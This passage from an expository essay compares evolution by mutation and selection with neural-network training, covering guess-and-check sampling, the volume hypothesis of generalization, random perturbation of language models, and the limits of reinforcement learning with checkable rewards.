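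Riegler discusses a system by Peter Angeline and Jordan Pollack that evolves computer programs. At random intervals, it compresses part of a program into a module, which mutation can't alter until another operation reopens it. The compression is a generative constraint, since no offspring can have a changed version of a closed module. But selection can still remove a bad module along with the programs that contain it. Riegler proposes that a single mutation should be able to switch a whole module on or off, and that modules in frequent use should be more likely to persist.

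He argues that canalization lets evolution avoid large regions of useless forms and so find complex ones much faster. That would make canalization valuable, but it doesn't show how a population would come to have it. *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (Huizinga, Stanley and Clune, 2017) reports that canalization is found throughout nature but almost never evolves in computer simulations. The exception it describes is a system in which people guide the evolution. A programmer who wants the benefits of canalization may therefore have to build it in, as Angeline and Pollack did.

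## Does the comparison fit better when solutions are sampled and then chosen?

Gradient descent does not produce solutions and choose among them in separate steps, because the loss helps determine which network comes next. A much cruder method, called guess and check, does separate the two. A program draws all of a network's parameters at random, tests the network on the training data, discards it if it makes a mistake, and repeats this until a network fits. The training data have no effect on which networks the program draws, so the draws are undirected, as mutations are.

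Guess and check is also free of the conserved quantities that limit gradient descent. If the program draws *a* and *b* from a wide enough range, it will eventually try a pair very close to (2, 0.5), a perfect solution that gradient descent with very small steps could not reach from starts near zero.

Researchers use the method to study why neural networks generalize, or do well on data outside their training set. A large network can fit its training data in many ways, and some of these give wrong answers on nearly everything else, but training seldom produces them. The optimizer may be biased against such solutions, or the network's architecture (the arrangement of its units and connections) may make them rare. If random networks that fit the data generalize as well as trained ones, the optimizer is not needed to explain why trained networks generalize.

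Suppose a program draws a million networks with random parameters. Of these, 1,000 compute a rule F, which is right on both the training data and new data. Another 10 compute a rule H, which fits the training data but is wrong on new data. The rest make mistakes on the training data. The program keeps only the 1,010 networks that fit the training data, and 99% of them compute F. Both rules pass the check, so H is scarce among the survivors only because random parameters seldom produce it. Some biomorphs are rare for the same reason. According to the volume hypothesis, real networks resemble this example, in that most parameter settings that fit the training data also do well on new data.

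### Random networks that fit the data

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) compared random networks with networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Ard Louis, a co-author, also worked on the biomorph study. The task was to classify handwritten digits as even or odd, using 10,000 training images and a network with two layers of 1,024 units. The study distinguished networks by the labels they gave to 100 test images. There are about 10³⁰ possible labellings, and more than half of them mislabel between 47 and 53 images.

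In a million training runs, SGD produced networks that misclassified 1.88% of the test images on average. Random networks that fit the training data misclassified an estimated 1.61%. The same few tens of labellings of the test images accounted for 90% of the results of each method. Mingard and colleagues concluded that SGD is not the main reason why these networks generalize.

Their figure for random networks is an estimate because nobody could draw enough networks to find one that fits 10,000 images. They used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that describes a random network's outputs exactly only if its layers are infinitely wide. They also took a network that classified pictures of clothing and added max pooling, which keeps only the strongest signal from each small patch of an image. This change in architecture altered the supply of solutions, and the most accurate labelling they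 had found became more probable among both random and trained networks.

Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, sampled actual networks. They used LeNet, a small image classifier with more than 10,000 parameters, and gave it between 2 and 32 training images from two classes. They could find a network that fitted every training image but misclassified 10,000 test images, so bad solutions existed. Yet the networks they found by guess and check were about as accurate on new images as those trained by SGD.

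That result depends on how they made the comparison. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, doubling its weights lowers the loss without changing any of its answers. Chiang and colleagues therefore rescaled the networks and compared only those with similar rescaled losses. They acknowledged that SGD would otherwise have done much better, because most of the random networks had higher losses. But SGD may help partly by reaching a lower loss, and comparing only networks with similar losses excludes that benefit.

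Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a further problem. Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from weights drawn between −1 and 1, which are unusually large. A network with such weights gives extreme outputs, so as soon as it fits the data its loss is tiny, the gradient almost vanishes, and training practically stops. Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with 2,000 LeNets and 16 images of the digits 0 and 7:

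| Method | Average accuracy on new images |
|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
| SGD from the large starting weights | 83.6% |
| SGD from standard starting weights | 96.3% |

The scale of the weights did not affect guess and check, because rescaling a layer of this network does not change which class it predicts. With standard starting weights, SGD made less than a quarter as many errors as guess and check.

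Peleg and Hein also used SGD to continue training random networks that already fitted all the training images. Nearly all became more accurate on new images. These networks had already been selected for fitting the training images, so the improvement came from SGD moving them to other solutions that fit.

Changing the size of the network further separated the influence of the optimizer from that of the architecture. Making the layers wider improved the networks that SGD found but had little effect on the random ones, so Peleg and Hein attributed the benefit to the optimizer. Adding layers made the random networks worse, and the SGD networks either worsened or stayed the same. Peleg and Hein attributed this harm to the architecture, though they did not claim that extra layers are harmful when data is plentiful.

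### Why a few images may not be enough

Guess and check is slow because each extra training image makes success less likely. A network that chose between two labels by coin toss would fit 16 images with probability 1 in 65,536, and 32 images with probability about 1 in 4 billion. The odds are different for real random networks, but the number of guesses needed still grows exponentially with the number of images, which is why Peleg and Hein stopped at 32.

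Small training sets also make the check weak. A network that gets 20% of all images wrong has a 0.8¹⁶, or about 3%, chance of classifying all 16 training images correctly. For a network that gets 1% wrong, the chance is about 85%. If random draws produce the poor network more than about 30 times as often as the good one, most of the survivors will be poor. With 300 training images, the draws would have to produce the poor network more than 10²⁷ times as often for most survivors to be poor. So the training data can remove poor solutions without help from the optimizer if there is enough data and the architecture produces some good solutions.

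Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, tested larger training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images from ten classes. Their three networks had between about 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. They estimated how many networks had each combination of training and test accuracy, instead of sampling random networks until one fit the training data. Their program flips a few weights at a time, counts its visits to each combination, and is more likely to make moves towards those it has visited less often. Once it visits all the combinations about equally often, the size of the correction each one needed indicates how common it is.

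Across the three architectures and two sets of images, the advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. Pakman and colleagues think this reconciles the earlier results. Peleg and Hein had found a large advantage with very few images, while Yang and colleagues had used much more data and found that typical random solutions often matched or beat SGD. Mingard and colleagues estimated near-equality with 10,000 images, which fits the same pattern. But 600 images is still a small training set, and networks whose weights have only two possible values may not behave like ordinary ones.

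Another way to study larger networks is to measure the size of the region around a trained network in which it keeps working. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) reports that this region is smaller around overfitted networks, which fit the training data but generalize badly. Pakman and colleagues point out that their own measurement is different because it counts networks by how well they do on new data.

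The size of such regions may also depend on the amount of data. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) proposes that the good solutions found with a large data set also exist with a small one, but occupy so little of the space that training does not find them. More data would then help by removing the larger regions that training finds instead.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that how well guess and check generalizes can depend on a network's width and depth. The proofs concern matrix factorization, a simplified problem in which several tables of numbers are multiplied together to reconstruct a hidden table from a few measurements. As these networks get wider, guess and check gets worse, until it does no better than a random draw that ignores the training data. Earlier proofs had shown that gradient descent can generalize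 well on this problem. As the networks get deeper, guess and check improves until it generalizes perfectly.

*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) gives a reason why random solutions can generalize in ReLU networks. If a small network can fit the data, a large one can reproduce it in a vast number of ways, because many of the spare weights can vary without affecting the output. Once there are enough training examples, solutions that behave like the small network therefore occupy far more of the weight space than poor ones. The paper's upper limit on the error roughly doubles when the large network doubles in width, although the number of weights roughly quadruples. Random solutions still generalize in this analysis when a small share of the training labels is wrong. These results are limits on the error rather than measurements, and nobody can run the method on networks of practical size.

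Guess and check thus separates production from sorting, so we can apply the calculation from the example of 1,000 eggs. Here *p* is the probability of drawing a certain kind of network, and *s* is the fraction of such networks that pass the check. Unlike an animal that survives, a network that passes leaves no offspring, so the procedure is a single generation of production and selection.

### Random changes to a trained language model

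Guess and check works much better when it starts from a good network. Developers first pretrain language models on a large amount of text, then train them further on particular tasks. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) replaced this further training with random guesses. They made up to several thousand versions of a pretrained model, each with small random changes to all its weights, and tested each version on a small set of problems. They kept the best 50 or so and combined their answers to each new problem by vote.

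With the same amount of computation, random guessing with voting mostly matched or outperformed PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods, on models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters. The comparison somewhat favours random guessing, because the models trained with the standard methods answered each question once, without a vote, and voting improves their results too.

The method scored close to zero with models that had not been pretrained. It did not improve a pretrained model with 0.1 billion parameters and helped one with 0.5 billion only a little, but the gains rose quickly from about 1.5 billion. Pretraining a large model therefore changes the supply of variants, making useful ones common close to the pretrained model. Most of the altered models were specialists. A change that improved performance in mathematics often reduced it in chemistry, much as a pleiotropic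 mutation can improve one trait and damage another.

The original method has only one generation. MIT's *Iterative RandOpt* adds further generations by training a single model to imitate the vote of the best variants, then repeating the process from that model. The selected variants therefore influence the next round, which makes this the closest of these procedures to evolution by mutation and selection. Its reported accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is 92.9%.

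### Sampling answers instead of networks

In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, a language model writes several answers to a problem. A program then gives each one a reward, usually 1 if it matches the known solution or passes a set of tests and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the rewarded answers more probable and the others less so. The model writes each batch of answers before the program calculates their rewards, so production comes before sorting.

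If a model answers correctly with probability *p* each time, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct is

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

The table gives this probability for a batch of 16 answers, a typical size for training, and for 256.

| Success rate per answer | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 15% | 92% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 2.5% |
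| 1 in a million | 0.0016% | 0.026% |

With batches of 16 answers and a success rate of 1%, about one batch in seven contains a correct answer for training to reinforce. At a success rate of one in a million, a developer would need an average of 62,500 batches for each correct answer. In batches without a correct answer, every answer gets a reward of 0, so the rewards don't distinguish good attempts from bad ones.

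This limit is a matter of degree. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and most models give every possible token some probability at each step, so they also give some probability to every answer of finite length. Even a program that chose among 50,000 tokens at random would eventually write a particular correct answer of 100 tokens, but its chance on any one attempt is about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰. In practice, an answer that rare is outside the reachable set, which depends on how many answers can be sampled.

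Sampling rules can turn a very small probability into zero. Many developers use top-p sampling, which at each step samples only from the most probable tokens that together have, say, 95% of the probability. An answer that needs a token from the remaining 5% can never appear. This is a strict generative constraint, but the developer can remove it by changing a setting.

Gan and Isola note that some kinds of reinforcement learning amount to reweighting the answers a pretrained model already gives. The calculation is the one that population geneticists use for a type's share after selection. If training makes correct answers 100 times as fit as wrong ones, a share of 1% becomes

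0.01 × 100 ÷ (0.01 × 100 + 0.99) ≈ 0.50,

while a share of one in a million becomes only about one in 10,000. A share of zero stays at zero.

The comparison fits real training less neatly because all of a model's answers depend on the same parameters. Reinforcing an answer to one problem can change the answers to every other problem, whereas the survival of one egg does not alter how the next one develops.

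### Does training extend what a model can do?

If reinforcement learning only reweights existing answers, a trained model should solve problems more reliably than its base model, but should not solve any that the base model never could. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by comparing pass@*k* before and after training. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion on six problem sets, ranging from school exercises to competitions. They also tested models trained to write code or answer questions about images.

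The trained models did better with one answer per problem, but the base models overtook them on every set of problems as *k* rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at *k* = 128. In one model followed during training, average pass@1 rose while pass@256 fell.

An invented example shows how both can happen. A base model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. Training raises its success on A to 90%, but makes the model favour an approach that solves B only once in 10,000 attempts.

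| Average over problems A and B | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 10.5% | 45% |
| pass@256 | 96% | 51% |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who asks each question once, although it has almost lost the ability to solve B.

A correct final answer can also come from faulty reasoning, and lucky guesses become more likely as *k* rises. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's working for the hardest school problems it had solved. At least one correct answer had sound reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the same was true for 5 of 6 of the hardest solvable questions from AIME24, a mathematics competition. Guessing is even less likely to explain correct code, which has to pass a set of tests. Yue and colleagues also found that the base models already gave a reasonable probability to the reasoning that the trained models used.

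Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to current methods and called for training on a larger scale with better exploration. Longer and more varied training might add new abilities, even if the training they tested mostly reweights existing answers. To show that training had added an ability, a developer would need a problem that the trained model solves and the base model cannot. No number of failures proves that the base model cannot solve a problem, just as examining a million normal embryos does not prove that a malformation is impossible. If the base model fails 256 times out of 256, we can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 1.2%.

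A base model's pass@*k* need not be an upper limit on what training can achieve, because each round of training changes the answers the model samples in the next. Suppose a hard problem requires three steps, and the model gets each one right 1% of the time, independently of the others. It solves the problem once in a million attempts, too rarely for training to reinforce. But if the developer uses a curriculum, starting with easier problems that need only one of the steps, about one in seven batches of 16 attempts will contain a correct answer. Once training has raised the success rate on each step to 50%, the model solves the hard problem 12.5% of the time, and 88% of batches contain a solution.

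The title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) answers yes to the question in Yue and colleagues' title, and both titles end with "Beyond the Base Model". Gan and Isola leave the question more open. Some of their randomly altered models solved problems the original had got wrong, but Gan and Isola could not tell how far the approach could exceed the original's abilities, and the gains levelled off as they made more guesses.

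Part of the disagreement is about the word "ability". A base model that succeeds once in 128 attempts is useful to a programmer whose tests can pick out the working program, but of little use to someone who cannot recognize the correct answer. Yue and colleagues say they use pass@*k* to find the limits of a model's reasoning, not to measure its usefulness. If training raises a success rate from one in a million to one in two, the solution was already possible in their sense, but for any practical purpose the model has gained an ability.

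### Changing the sampler or the reward

When a trained model never gives good answers to some kind of problem, a developer can investigate the cause by sampling many answers from the model as it was before reinforcement learning and using a reliable checker, independent of the reward, to find any good ones. A biologist investigating a missing form does much the same by counting embryos before any have died.

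If the model produces no good answers, a better reward will not help, because there are none to reinforce. The developer has to change what the model produces, for example by sampling more widely, adding hints to the prompt or starting with easier problems. Another option is distillation, where a model learns from a stronger model's answers. Yue and colleagues found that distillation could give a model new ways of reasoning, unlike the reinforcement learning they tested.

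If good answers appear but the reward gives them 0, the developer should change the reward, because more sampling would only produce more good answers that score 0. A third possibility is that the reward is right but training uses it poorly, as when training improves performance on problem A but worsens it on problem B. Sampling from the base model also reveals this, because the answers that training has made rare are still common there.

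A good answer may get no reward merely because of its format. Many checkers for GSM8K accept a number only if it follows a certain marker. Suppose that 60 of 100 answers contain the right number, but only half of these put it in the right place. The checker accepts

100 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 30

answers. Training that corrected only the format would double the score without improving the model's mathematics. Gan and Isola measured this effect for a model with 3 billion parameters, whose accuracy on GSM8K reached 86.7% with random guessing and voting. Correcting the format contributed 19.0 percentage points of that, and solving problems that the original model had got wrong contributed 12.3.

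Correctness resembles external selection, because which answer succeeds depends on the problem. A rule about format or length resembles internal selection, because it rejects the same kinds of answer whatever the problem is. For example, if a model has to stop after 16,384 tokens, as in Yue and colleagues' mathematics tests, an answer that hasn't reached its result by then will fail in algebra and geometry alike, so in Arthur's terms its fitness profile is flat.

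The resemblance is weaker when an answer lacks a marker. Its parts work together and a human reader would accept it, so it fails only because one particular checker requires the marker. A computer program whose parts contradict each other is closer to a badly coordinated embryo. If one part calls a function that no other part defines, the program will crash whenever it reaches that line, whatever task it was meant to perform.
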